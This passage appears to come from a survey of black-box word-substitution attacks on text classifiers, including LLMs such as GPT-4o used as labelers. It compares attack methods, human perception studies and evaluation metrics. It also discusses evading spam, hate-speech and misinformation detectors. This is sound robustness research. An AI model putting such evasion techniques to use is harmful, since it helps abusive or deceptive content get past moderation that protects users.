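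Each estimate of $p_S$ takes several queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice among candidate sets as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to keep testing. Each set corresponds to a machine, and the attack uses its queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. This stage can take up to 80 of the 100 queries, and the attack uses the rest to replace words.

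The bandit method guarantees that the chosen set is within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The experiments set $\epsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.85$, so the set is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15. Since $p_S$ lies between 0 and 1, this guarantees almost nothing, and the method chooses the set using only a handful of samples.

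Words that are enough to keep the predicted label may not be the ones an attacker should change. In the invented review "a superb, moving and funny film", keeping "superb" may be enough to keep the label, but replacing it leaves "moving" and "funny", either of which could also be enough.

PivotAttack still does well in practice, judging by its success rates and shares of changed words against BERT with 100 queries. HyGloadAttack, a 2024 method, starts from a randomly altered text and combines estimated gradients with word exchanges.

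| Dataset | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | LeapAttack | HyGloadAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews (MR) | 47.5% / 5.9% | 40.1% / 5.8% | 37.6% / 5.0% | 41.3% / 5.7% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% / 6.4% | 27.2% / 6.1% | 22.5% / 6.2% | 25.0% / 6.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% / 1.9% | 36.6% / 3.0% | 32.2% / 2.9% | 36.0% / 3.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% / 2.2% | 13.4% / 2.5% | 12.0% / 2.6% | 16.3% / 3.3% |
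| Yelp reviews | 9.7% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 2.6% | 6.1% / 2.6% | 9.7% / 2.1% |

The Yelp reviews average 133 words, so changing 1.0% of them means changing little more than one word per review. With 100 queries on long texts, PivotAttack seems to succeed mostly where changing one well-chosen word is enough.

The pivot set accounts for only part of PivotAttack's success. Choosing the set at random lowered the success rate against an LSTM from 50.6% to 46.0% on short movie reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. On the movie reviews, this puts PivotAttack behind LimeAttack, which reached 48.3%.

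### LBA: sampling combinations of positions

LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, goes back to the random first step and changes how the attack repairs the text. SSPAttack and HQA-Attack improve one position, fix it and go on to the next. If an early choice was poor, later steps have to work around it. LBA can return to any changed position at any time. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

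1. Pick one of the changed positions at random and put a random synonym there.
2. Score the new text by its quality and by the importance of that position.
3. Accept or reject the text at random, with better acceptance chances for higher scores. Only accepted texts go to the victim model.
4. If the label is still wrong, restore as many original words as possible and keep the text if it is the best so far.

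The method borrows from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is easy to score but hard to sample directly. Its quality score gives a weight of 0.50 to reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 to sentence similarity, 0.15 to grammar and 0.10 to perplexity. The printed formula gives higher scores to texts with higher perplexity, which is probably a mistake. The method raises a position's importance each time a change there produces a text with the wrong label.

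LBA samples combinations only from the positions that its random first step left changed, although Guo and colleagues present it as covering all combinations of positions. Six such positions give 63 possible combinations, compared with about a million for a 20-word review. If the first step misses the most damaging word, LBA never tries it. Restricting the search makes it feasible with 50 queries.

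All the label-only attacks in the experiments start from the same random texts, so they have the same success rate and their edit sizes are measured on the same texts. These are the results against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Dataset | Queries per text | Shared success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by best label-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% (TextHoaxer) |
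| Short movie reviews | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% (HQA-Attack) |
| News items | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% (TextHoaxer) |
| News items | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% (HQA-Attack) |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% (TextHoaxer) |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% (TextHoaxer) |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% (TextHoaxer) |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% (TextHoaxer) |

LBA changes fewer words than the other attacks, and the gap is largest when queries are scarce. With a larger query budget, LBA's edits barely shrink, while those of the other attacks shrink more. Against an LSTM on IMDB with 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack changed 2.2% of the words and LBA changed 1.9%.

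Guo and colleagues left any attack out of the quality comparison if its success rate was more than 20 percentage points below the others. At the smallest budget, this rule excluded TextFooler on all four datasets, although TextFooler had better figures than LBA in 15 of the 16 comparisons of edit size, similarity, grammar and perplexity. On IMDB with 400 queries, for example, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words and LBA changed 4.2%.

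The rule is reasonable because TextFooler succeeded on 40.3% of those reviews and LBA on 87.3%, so TextFooler's average covers mostly easy texts. But excluding TextFooler hides the fact that an attacker who can see probabilities and wants only a few successes with small edits might prefer it. Comparing the two attacks on the texts that both flipped would have been better than excluding one. The exclusion matters less at the largest budget, where LBA succeeded more often and changed fewer words than TextFooler on every dataset.

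Nobody seems to have compared LBA with PivotAttack directly. With 100 queries against BERT on short movie reviews, LBA succeeded on 93.6% of texts and changed 12.4% of the words, while PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% and changed 5.9%. These figures come from different papers, but they suggest that neither attack is better on both measures.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text if the prompt asks only for a label. Label-only attacks suit this setting, and three of the papers tested it on short movie reviews.

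| Attack | Victim model | Accuracy before attack | Queries | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | GPT-3 | 82.0% | 100 | 61.0% | 4.8% |
| LimeAttack | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.0% | 100 | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| PivotAttack | Gemma 3, 1B | 71.5% | 100 | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 79.7% | 100 | 44.1% | 6.4% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 100 | 32.1% | 6.4% |
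| LBA | Vicuna, 7B | not given | 50 | 96.6% | 11.4% |
| LBA | LLaMA-2, 7B | not given | 50 | 89.6% | 14.9% |
| LBA | GPT-4o | not given | 50 | 71.7% | 19.8% |

The victim models that were more accurate before the attack were mostly harder to fool. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on the task raised its accuracy under attack from about 45% to 66%. BERT's accuracy was about 45% under the same attack and budget.

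Success rates mean little when the model can hardly do the task. PivotAttack had a 93.5% success rate on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, but the model had classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly, among ten categories, before the attack. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy rose to 64.0% and the success rate fell to 46.2%. PivotAttack's lead over other attacks is also small on the fine-tuned model. On Yelp, it succeeded on 3.9% of reviews and LimeAttack on 3.7%.

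LBA's high success rates come with large edits. Against GPT-4o on Yelp reviews, it changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 in an average review, and the competing attacks changed over 30%. These results don't show that a few subtle synonyms can mislead GPT-4o. The exact model tested is also unclear, because the paper gives the version name of a text-to-speech model. All the models in the table are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current models.

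Refusals also complicate the success rates. Suppose a model labels 100 original reviews correctly. After an attack, it gives the wrong label for 30, the right label for 60 and refuses to answer for 10. The success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures, 33% if the evaluation drops them, and 40% if any answer other than the right label counts as a success. *PivotAttack* doesn't report how many texts it dropped or make clear whether they include refusals of altered texts. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they counted refusals. If they counted every answer other than the correct label as a flip, some of LBA's successes against the chat models could be refusals.

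## How can an attack change fewer words, and are smaller edits harder to notice?

Most attacks aren't designed to make small edits. They raise the score until the label flips, and a text with ten changed words counts as much as one with two. Beam search makes small edits only because it tests so many replacements before each change, and the label-only attacks reduce theirs by restoring original words. An attacker can also control edit size during the search by capping it, penalising it in the score, or minimising it as a separate objective.

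### Caps and penalties

A cap rejects any text with more than a set share of changed words. It needs no extra queries per step, but it turns some successes into failures. The strictest cap allows one changed word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of successes that already met this cap for each of three attacks against BERT. The "one-word success" columns below give each success rate multiplied by that share.

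| Attack | News: success | News: successes with one changed word | News: one-word success | Movie reviews: success | Movie reviews: successes with one changed word | Movie reviews: one-word success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |

On short movie reviews, half to two thirds of the successful attacks needed to change only one word. The one-word rates probably understate how often these attacks could succeed if they were limited to one change. TextFooler keeps its first replacement even when it fails, whereas an attack designed for a single change would undo it and try another word.

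A penalty is more flexible. The attack maximises something like

$$(1 - p) - \lambda k$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, $k$ is the number of changed words and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Take the earlier invented review of a "warm, funny and honest film", which the model labels positive with probability 0.90. "Comical" for "funny" lowers this to 0.70, and "heated" and "blunt" together lower it to 0.45 and flip the label. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the original text scores 0.10, the one-word edit 0.25 and the two-word edit 0.45, so the search heads for the success. With $\lambda = 0.25$, they score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the search prefers to leave the review alone. A price that suits this review may be too high for one that needs five changes. The label-only attack LBA also weights edit size in its score, but it avoids this trap because it starts from a text that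 already has the wrong label.

### HydraText: edit size as a second objective

HydraText, the attack in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, needs no price per word. It keeps three separate measures of each text:

- a deception score, which is one minus the probability of the correct label, or exactly 1 if the label has flipped;
- the number of changed words;
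- similarity to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, which only breaks ties on the other two.

The search runs like this:

1. Start a population that contains only the original text.
2. Pick a text from the population at random and make three variants. One replaces another word, one restores an original word, and one exchanges a replacement for a different one.
3. Query the victim model with each variant, unless its answer is already in store.
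4. Add every variant that no text in the population dominates. Remove any text that the new one equals or beats on both deception score and number of changed words.
5. Repeat up to 2,000 times, or until the attack has tried every one-step variant of the highest-scoring text. Return that text.

Step 4 keeps at most one text for each number of changed words. Texts that fool the model all score 1, so it keeps at most one of them, the one with the fewest changes. Every other text in the population has fewer changes than that one, so the attack spends most of its later queries looking for a successful text with even fewer changes.

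In the film review, HydraText keeps "comical" (one word, score 0.30) and drops "heated" (one word, score 0.28), just as greedy search does. But suppose that "comical" and "blunt" together score 0.40. HydraText adds that text to its population. An exchange can restore one word and replace a different one, so HydraText can then undo "comical" and add "heated". The resulting edit, "heated" and "blunt", changes two words and flips the label.

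The attack makes three queries per round, or at most 6,000 per text. The results are for BERT, on texts of 10 to 100 words. An edit of more than 25% of the words counted as a failure.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Modification rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 99.3% | 5.8% | 221 |
| IMDB reviews | Particle swarm | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2,912 |
| IMDB reviews | HydraText | 100.0% | 3.7% | 1,324 |
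| Short movie reviews | TextFooler | 78.6% | 14.7% | 128 |
| Short movie reviews | Particle swarm | 84.6% | 11.2% | 502 |
| Short movie reviews | HydraText | 86.1% | 10.8% | 272 |
| News items | TextFooler | 57.5% | 12.9% | 338 |
| News items | Particle swarm | 66.4% | 13.6% | 5,126 |
| News items | HydraText | 75.0% | 11.7% | 1,357 |

HydraText dominates particle swarm on all three datasets. Both took their replacements from HowNet, so the search method explains most of the difference between them. Compared with TextFooler, HydraText changes fewer words but uses more queries. On IMDB, it used about 1,100 more queries and changed at most about two fewer words per review, since no review had more than 100 words.

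When an attacker can see only the predicted label, HydraText uses the number of changed words as the deception score until the label flips. Unsuccessful texts with different numbers of changes therefore never dominate each other, and the search keeps trying random replacements at every edit size. On news items, HydraText succeeded on 96.3% of texts and changed 8.7% of the words, compared with 91.3% and 11.9% for Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack, but it used 11% more queries.

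Surprisingly, this version did better than the one that uses probabilities, which reached only 75.0% on the news items and made larger edits. This is probably because the label-only version chose from synonyms instead of HowNet's words.

### When one word is enough

Xu and colleagues went further and built an attack that only ever changes one word. They start with a measure of how dangerous each word in the model's vocabulary is. The flip capability $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified texts whose label flips when $w$ replaces some word in them. The robustness measure $\rho$ is the share of all text-and-word pairs for which no position works, which gives

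$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. With two texts and three words, of which one flips both texts, one flips a single text and one flips neither, the capabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\rho$ is 50%.

Xu and colleagues computed $\rho$ exactly for BERT by trying every word in every position. It was 90.9% for news, which took 197 hours on one graphics card, and 83.8% for movie reviews, which took 115 hours. The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so even at these values about 2,700 words can flip the label of the average news item, and about 4,900 can flip that of the average movie review. A faster method uses gradients to pick the most promising replacements and tests only those. It can miss some flips, so it gives an upper bound on $\rho$.

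A $\rho$ of 100% wouldn't be desirable. The measure counts every flip, even when the new word changes the meaning, so a model could reach 100% only by ignoring changes such as replacing "great" with "awful". $\rho$ can also make a model look more robust than it is. After training on one-word edits, BERT's $\rho$ on movie reviews rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. The one-word attack still succeeded on 61.8% of the test reviews, down from 93.5%.

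SP-Attack builds its candidates by placing each of the 50 words with the highest flip capability in every position. It queries the model with randomly chosen candidates until 50 of them flip the label, then returns the best one by sentence similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of movie reviews, roughly matching CLARE while changing only one word. Finding the 50 words requires gradients, but anyone who has the list can run the attack without them. The attack isn't especially query-efficient, since it needs at least 50 queries to collect its 50 flips.

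Human raters judged that SP-Attack's movie reviews kept their original label more often than TextFooler's (93% against 69%). Although SP-Attack changed only one word, its reviews scored about the same as TextFooler's on fluency (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5) and similarity to the original (4.02 and 3.93).

### One bad word against three good ones

In the invented review "a film with minor flaws, a great cast and a clever plot", changing "film" to "movie", "great" to "superb" and "clever" to "smart" alters a quarter of the words but keeps the opinion the same, while changing only "minor" to "major" alters 8% of the words and turns a small reservation into a serious complaint. A masked language model could easily suggest "major" as a replacement.

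An edit that changes fewer words can make less sense than one that changes more. One review that HydraText attacked calls an actor good as a "gangster wannabe" but adds that the film is "certainly not number 1". HydraText changed "good" to "skillful" and "certainly" to "surely", which keeps the meaning. The particle swarm attack changed only "number" to "variable", and the resulting phrase, "certainly not variable 1", makes no sense.

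One film review contains the phrase "as saccharine as it is disposable". HydraText replaced "disposable" with "expendable", the genetic attack replaced it with "usable", and particle swarm replaced it with "convenient". All three edits have a modification rate of 17%, but only HydraText's keeps the criticism of the film.

Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's replacements were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word, and they recommend that attacks identify a word's sense before replacing it. This would remove many bad edits but also shrink the search space, and so probably lower the success rate.

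### Do people notice larger edits more?

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to change words in IMDB reviews until a RoBERTa classifier gave the wrong label, while keeping the text natural and its meaning intact. The workers could see the model's confidence after each change, and colours showed them which words mattered most. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of these texts and of the texts that four automated attacks produced from the same 170 reviews. The last two columns of the table cover only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment.

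| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 |

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are far more efficient than the algorithms, but their figure of 10.9 queries leaves out those that produced the colours. The colours take one query per word, or over 200 for an average-length IMDB review, which brings the total for people close to BAE's. People were also slow, taking 111 minutes on average for four reviews, or nearly half an hour each. Combining the success rate with the share of texts that kept the sentiment gives valid adversarial texts for roughly 28% of the reviews attacked by people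 and about 92% of those attacked by TextFooler.

Naturalness fell as the share of changed words rose ($r = -0.31$), but edit size accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how natural the texts seemed ($r^2 \approx 0.10$). BAE, for example, made the smallest edits, but 92% of its texts contained more grammatical errors than the originals, compared with 57% for TextFooler and 22% for particle swarm.

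In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey, with 378 people and nine attacks on three sets of reviews. Participants saw original and altered texts of up to 50 words without knowing which was which. They labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether they thought a computer had altered the text. Here are five of the attacks.

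| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |

BAE, which replaces words with ones suggested by a language model, made readers less suspicious than most attacks did, but almost half the time it changed which label they thought was correct.

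Larger edits made readers more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but they did not make readers more likely to assign the wrong label. Readers also spotted about the same share of the changed words whether the edit was small or large. Clarity predicted suspicion better than edit size did. Readers suspected a computer in 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they called unclear, and in 26% of those they called very clear.

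The survey used roughly equal numbers of texts at each edit size, up to 40% of the words. Attacks don't produce each edit size equally often, so the share of altered texts that readers would suspect from an actual attack may differ from the survey's overall 60%.

Text length also seems to matter. BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successful attacks on Mozes and colleagues' long reviews, but in 55% of those on the short texts. In a small check of TF-Attack by Li, Chen and colleagues, ten crowdworkers correctly labelled 93% of original IMDB reviews and 87% of altered ones, a drop of 6 points compared with 17 in the survey. Readers of a long review have plenty of unchanged sentences to judge by, so a few bad words mislead them less.

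In HydraText's own human study, five film fans judged that 77.8% of its altered short movie reviews kept their label, compared with 66.7% for particle swarm. They also rated its texts as more natural (3.59 against 3.18 out of 5). The two attacks changed almost the same share of words in these reviews, 10.8% and 11.2%, so the choice of words must account for most of the difference.

If edit size is a poor guide, an attack could try to reduce suspicion directly. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) collected ratings of how suspicious altered sentences look, whereas earlier studies had asked only for a yes or no. The difference matters because readers often disagree. In the data from Morris and colleagues' study, TextFooler changed three words in each of two film reviews. Five of ten judges thought that a computer had altered the first review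 and six thought so of the second, compared with one and zero for the unaltered versions.

Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to steer attacks towards less suspicious texts. This directly targets how suspicious a text looks to people, but the attack may exploit the predictor's mistakes, as attacks already do with sentence encoders and grammar checkers. People would still have to check the results. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) hired two linguists to compare altered texts, because automatic measures had matched human judgement poorly in earlier work.

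### Does an edit have to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers require edits to be hard to notice, though most real attackers don't need them to be. Someone sending an abusive message needs it to get past the filter and be understood, and it doesn't matter if the reader notices the altered spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore give first priority to fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries, and second priority to small edits and fluent text.

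By that standard, careful synonym attacks can be worse than crude ones. In one of their examples, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" in an offensive sentence, which confuses readers rather than offending them. These attacks also did badly on some of the security tasks that Chen and colleagues tested. TextFooler got 0.2% of emails past a spam detector, using 962 queries on average, and 10.4% of messages past a hate-speech detector.

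Chen and colleagues think that small edits matter more for training data, where quality counts, than for attackers. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), takes almost the opposite view. It accepts noticeable edits only when the purpose is to make a model more robust, on the grounds that people and grammar checkers would catch them in a real attack.

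The survey assumes a person or program that will reject a strange text, while Chen and colleagues assume a recipient who will read the message anyway. Both situations occur. Tonni and colleagues point to fake reviews, which fail if customers can see that a computer wrote them, and to phishing emails, whose recipients learn to look for clumsy language. Chen and colleagues agree that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with the attacker's main goals.

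Both sides agree that the text must keep its meaning. An attack fails if an abusive message no longer offends or a test review's sentiment changes. Someone testing a model can ignore whether readers would find the text suspicious, and can accept ten changed words as readily as two, but must still know whether the original label is correct. Modification rate is least useful for checking this, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether readers gave a text its original label.

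## How can attacks be compared on all three measures at once?

Researchers compare attacks on strength, edit size and running time in three main ways. They fix two of the measures and compare the third, list the attacks that no other attack dominates, or combine the measures into one score. They can reach different winners from the same results, depending on the method they use.

### Fixing two measures and comparing the third

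*PivotAttack* compares success rates under a fixed query budget and probably also an edit limit. Guo and colleagues compare the edit sizes of label-only attacks at equal budgets and success rates. *Prior Convictions* (2018), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, compares the average number of queries at equal numbers of successes.

Two attacks are easy to compare when they are equal on two of the three measures. Against one victim model, PivotAttack and TextHacker both succeeded on 12.9% of Yelp reviews with the same budget, but PivotAttack changed 1.6% of the words and TextHacker changed 3.0%.

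Choosing the limits is difficult. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) counts an attack as failed if it changes more than 25% of the words, while LimeAttack's evaluation sets the limit at 10%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words on average in its attacks on BERT, so it would probably keep many of its successes under the 25% limit but lose most under the 10% limit.

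Some papers limit neither queries nor edits. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of image attacks, classifies each paper's definition of success by three yes-or-no questions: whether the model must give a wrong answer, whether the attack must stay within a query budget, and whether it must stay within an edit limit. Success rates are comparable only when all three answers and the values of any limits match.

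### Listing the undominated attacks

A Pareto front needs no limits or weights, but it often rules out few attacks. In the GAversary experiment on BERT, all three attacks are on the front.

The front also grows with the number of measures. If eight attacks were ranked independently on each measure, on average about 2.7 would be undominated with two measures, 4.5 with three and 5.8 with four. Dominance is even rarer with real measures because they trade off against each other. Almost any attack can therefore be undominated in a paper that adds similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors to the usual three measures.

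Leaving out a measure can make an attack appear to dominate its rivals. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* reports that HydraText dominated all its rivals, but only on modification rate and sentence similarity. PWWS and TextFooler used far fewer queries, so HydraText doesn't dominate them once queries are included.

Most attacks also have settings, such as a cap on changed words, and varying them produces a curve of results. Comparing only one point from each curve can make an attack look dominated when a different setting would put it on the Pareto front.

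### Combining the measures into one score

Hossam and colleagues use a score for success per query, which they call Query Efficiency:

$$\text{Query Efficiency} = \frac{\text{accuracy before attack} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{mean queries per text}}$$

In the paper that introduced Explain2Attack, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 80.3 points with 980.5 queries per review, or 0.082 points per query. Explain2Attack achieved 0.093 points per query. This measure leaves out the computation needed to train Explain2Attack's selector network, because the training takes no queries to the victim model.

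Queries per successful attack is the total number of queries, including those spent on failures, divided by the number of successes. Some papers use the same name for the mean number of queries over successful attacks only.

Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, where lower is supposed to be better. Against BERT on short movie reviews, Explain2Attack used slightly more queries than TextFooler (184 against 182) and changed more words (4.8 against 4.2). It still got the better score, 38.6 against 43.5, because changing more words lowers the ratio.

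The Effectiveness Differential Ratio (EDR), from Ghosh and Rusert, compares a new attack with a baseline by adding the relative change in success rate to the relative saving in queries. If $S$ is the success rate and $Q$ the mean number of queries, it simplifies to a difference of two ratios:

$$\text{EDR} = \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{base}}} + \frac{Q_{\text{base}} - Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{base}}} = \frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{base}}} - \frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{base}}}$$

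Against ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on IMDB, with a limit of 15 changed words, ranking succeeded on 47.0% of reviews with 318 queries, and halving succeeded on 31.5% with 172. Halving had 0.67 of ranking's success rate and used 0.54 of its queries, so its EDR is 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13. The EDR is above zero exactly when the new attack has more successes per query than the baseline, so its sign adds nothing to that simpler score. An attack that does nothing has an EDR of zero, the same as the baseline.

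### The score picks the winner

These scores use Singh and colleagues' results for BERT on short movie reviews. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 84.2%.

| Score | BAE | A2T | GAversary | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, in points | 47.8 | 24.5 | 64.7 | GAversary |
| Drop per query | 0.76 | 1.38 | 0.49 | A2T |
| Drop per percent of words changed | 3.48 | 2.03 | 3.12 | BAE |
| Drop per 100 seconds of the run | 3.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 | A2T |

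Each attack is best on at least one score. The drop per 100 seconds, shown in the last row, also depends on the victim model. Against WordCNN, it is 108 points for GAversary, 28 for A2T and 7 for BAE.

The EDR doesn't settle which attack is best either, because the top-scoring attack can change with the baseline. With BAE as the baseline, A2T scores highest at 0.23, ahead of BAE at zero and GAversary at −0.75. With GAversary as the baseline, BAE scores highest at 0.26, and A2T scores 0.24.

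Ratios also favour attacks that give up early. An attack that submits one altered text per review and flips 5% of the labels lowers accuracy by about 5 points per query. This is several times better than A2T's ratio, but nobody testing a model's robustness would prefer that attack.

A score makes sense when its weights match what the user would pay. Suppose a service charges 20 cents per 100 queries, the price in an earlier experiment, and we ignore A2T's need for gradients. If the query counts are averages over all the test reviews, attacking 100 reviews costs about $13 with BAE, $3.50 with A2T and $26.50 with GAversary. If a flipped label is worth less than 15 cents, none of the three attacks is worth running. A2T is the best choice between 15 and 39 cents, BAE between 39 and 82 cents, and GAversary above that.

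### The BODEGA score for misinformation detectors

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object to fixed similarity thresholds because nobody knows how many words can change before a news story stops being credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, scores each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

- confusion, which is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if not;
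- a semantic score from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1;
- a character score, which is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

In the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!", replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven character edits in 67 characters, so the character score is 0.90. If BLEURT gave 0.80 and the classifier's decision changed, the text would score 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. An attack's BODEGA score is the mean of these scores over all texts, counting failed attacks as zero.

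Here are five attacks on classifiers that look for propaganda in single sentences, averaged over four victim models. DeepWordBug changes characters instead of words.

| Attack | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Character score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.20 | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 27 |
| TextFooler | 0.41 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 62 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.46 | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 76 |
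| PWWS | 0.46 | 74% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 132 |
| Genetic attack | 0.49 | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 887 |

DeepWordBug makes the subtlest edits but rarely succeeds, and the score reflects both. The score doesn't include the number of queries, so the genetic attack ranks first, 0.03 ahead of BERT-Attack, even though it uses nearly 12 times as many queries.

This matters when researchers tune an attack to raise its score. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry to a competition that used BODEGA. The team raised the number of candidates BERT-Attack tries per word from 36 to 72 and loosened one of its filters. The score rose by 0.01 to 0.06 in 14 of 15 tests, but the attack used up to 72% more queries.

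The character score is also not well suited to word-level attacks. Replacing "minor" with "major" takes two character edits and replacing "film" with "movie" takes five, so only BLEURT can penalise the worse replacement, and it sometimes fails to. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts, 20 from each of four tasks, and judged that 14 had changed meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those 14 were rumour threads from Twitter.

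### How averages over successes mislead

Papers usually average edit size, and often the number of queries, over successful attacks only, which makes attacks that succeed only on easy texts look better than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews, all classified correctly before the attack, 40 are easy to flip and 60 are hard.

- Attack X flips the 40 easy reviews, changing 10% of the words with 40 queries each. It fails on all the hard ones after 200 queries each.
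- Attack Y flips the 40 easy reviews, changing 5% of the words with 30 queries each. It also flips 50 hard ones, changing 25% of the words with 150 queries each, and fails on the other 10 after 200 queries each.

Y is at least as good as X on every review. The averages over successes suggest the opposite.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Words changed, successes only | 10% | 16.1% |
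| Queries, successes only | 40 | 97 |
| Queries, all attacked texts | 136 | 107 |
| Queries per success, counting failures | 340 | 119 |
| Words changed, texts both attacks flipped | 10% | 5% |
| Queries, texts both attacks flipped | 40 | 30 |

The same effect appears in Ghosh and Rusert's experiment with ALBERT. Halving used 46% fewer queries over all attacked reviews and 61% fewer over successful attacks only. But it also succeeded less often, so it used only 19% fewer queries per success when the queries from failed attacks are included.

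The usual remedy is to compare attacks only on the texts where all of them succeeded. *Square Attack* (2019) does this for image attacks. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses the images where the weakest attack succeeded. On small images, its attack used 33% fewer queries than its closest rival when each attack was averaged over its own successes, and 53% fewer when both were averaged over the images where the weakest attack succeeded.

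This remedy has its own bias, because the comparison includes only texts that the weakest attack can flip. In the invented case, a third attack, Z, might flip the same 90 reviews as Y but use more queries on preparation, so that it takes 70 queries on each easy review and 80 on each hard one. On the 90 reviews that Y and Z both flip, Z averages 76 queries and Y 97. Adding X, the weakest attack, leaves only the 40 easy reviews and reverses the order, with Y averaging 30 queries and Z 70.

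Papers can avoid the problem by plotting the share of all texts flipped within each number of queries, because texts that the attack fails to flip still count in the total. A similar plot works for edit size. Papers can also report results for each text. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this for measuring a model's worst case, where a text counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. In the earlier comparison on 500 news items, running PWWS after the Bayesian attack would flip only five more texts.

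### Other differences between experiments

The choice of texts can affect the results as much as the choice of attack. Przybyła and colleagues ran each attack on all the texts, and then on only the non-credible ones that the classifier had flagged, which are the ones a spreader of rumours would want to alter. Against BERT on rumour threads, the best BODEGA score was 0.20 with 4,425 queries on all the texts, and 0.39 with 174 queries on the flagged ones.

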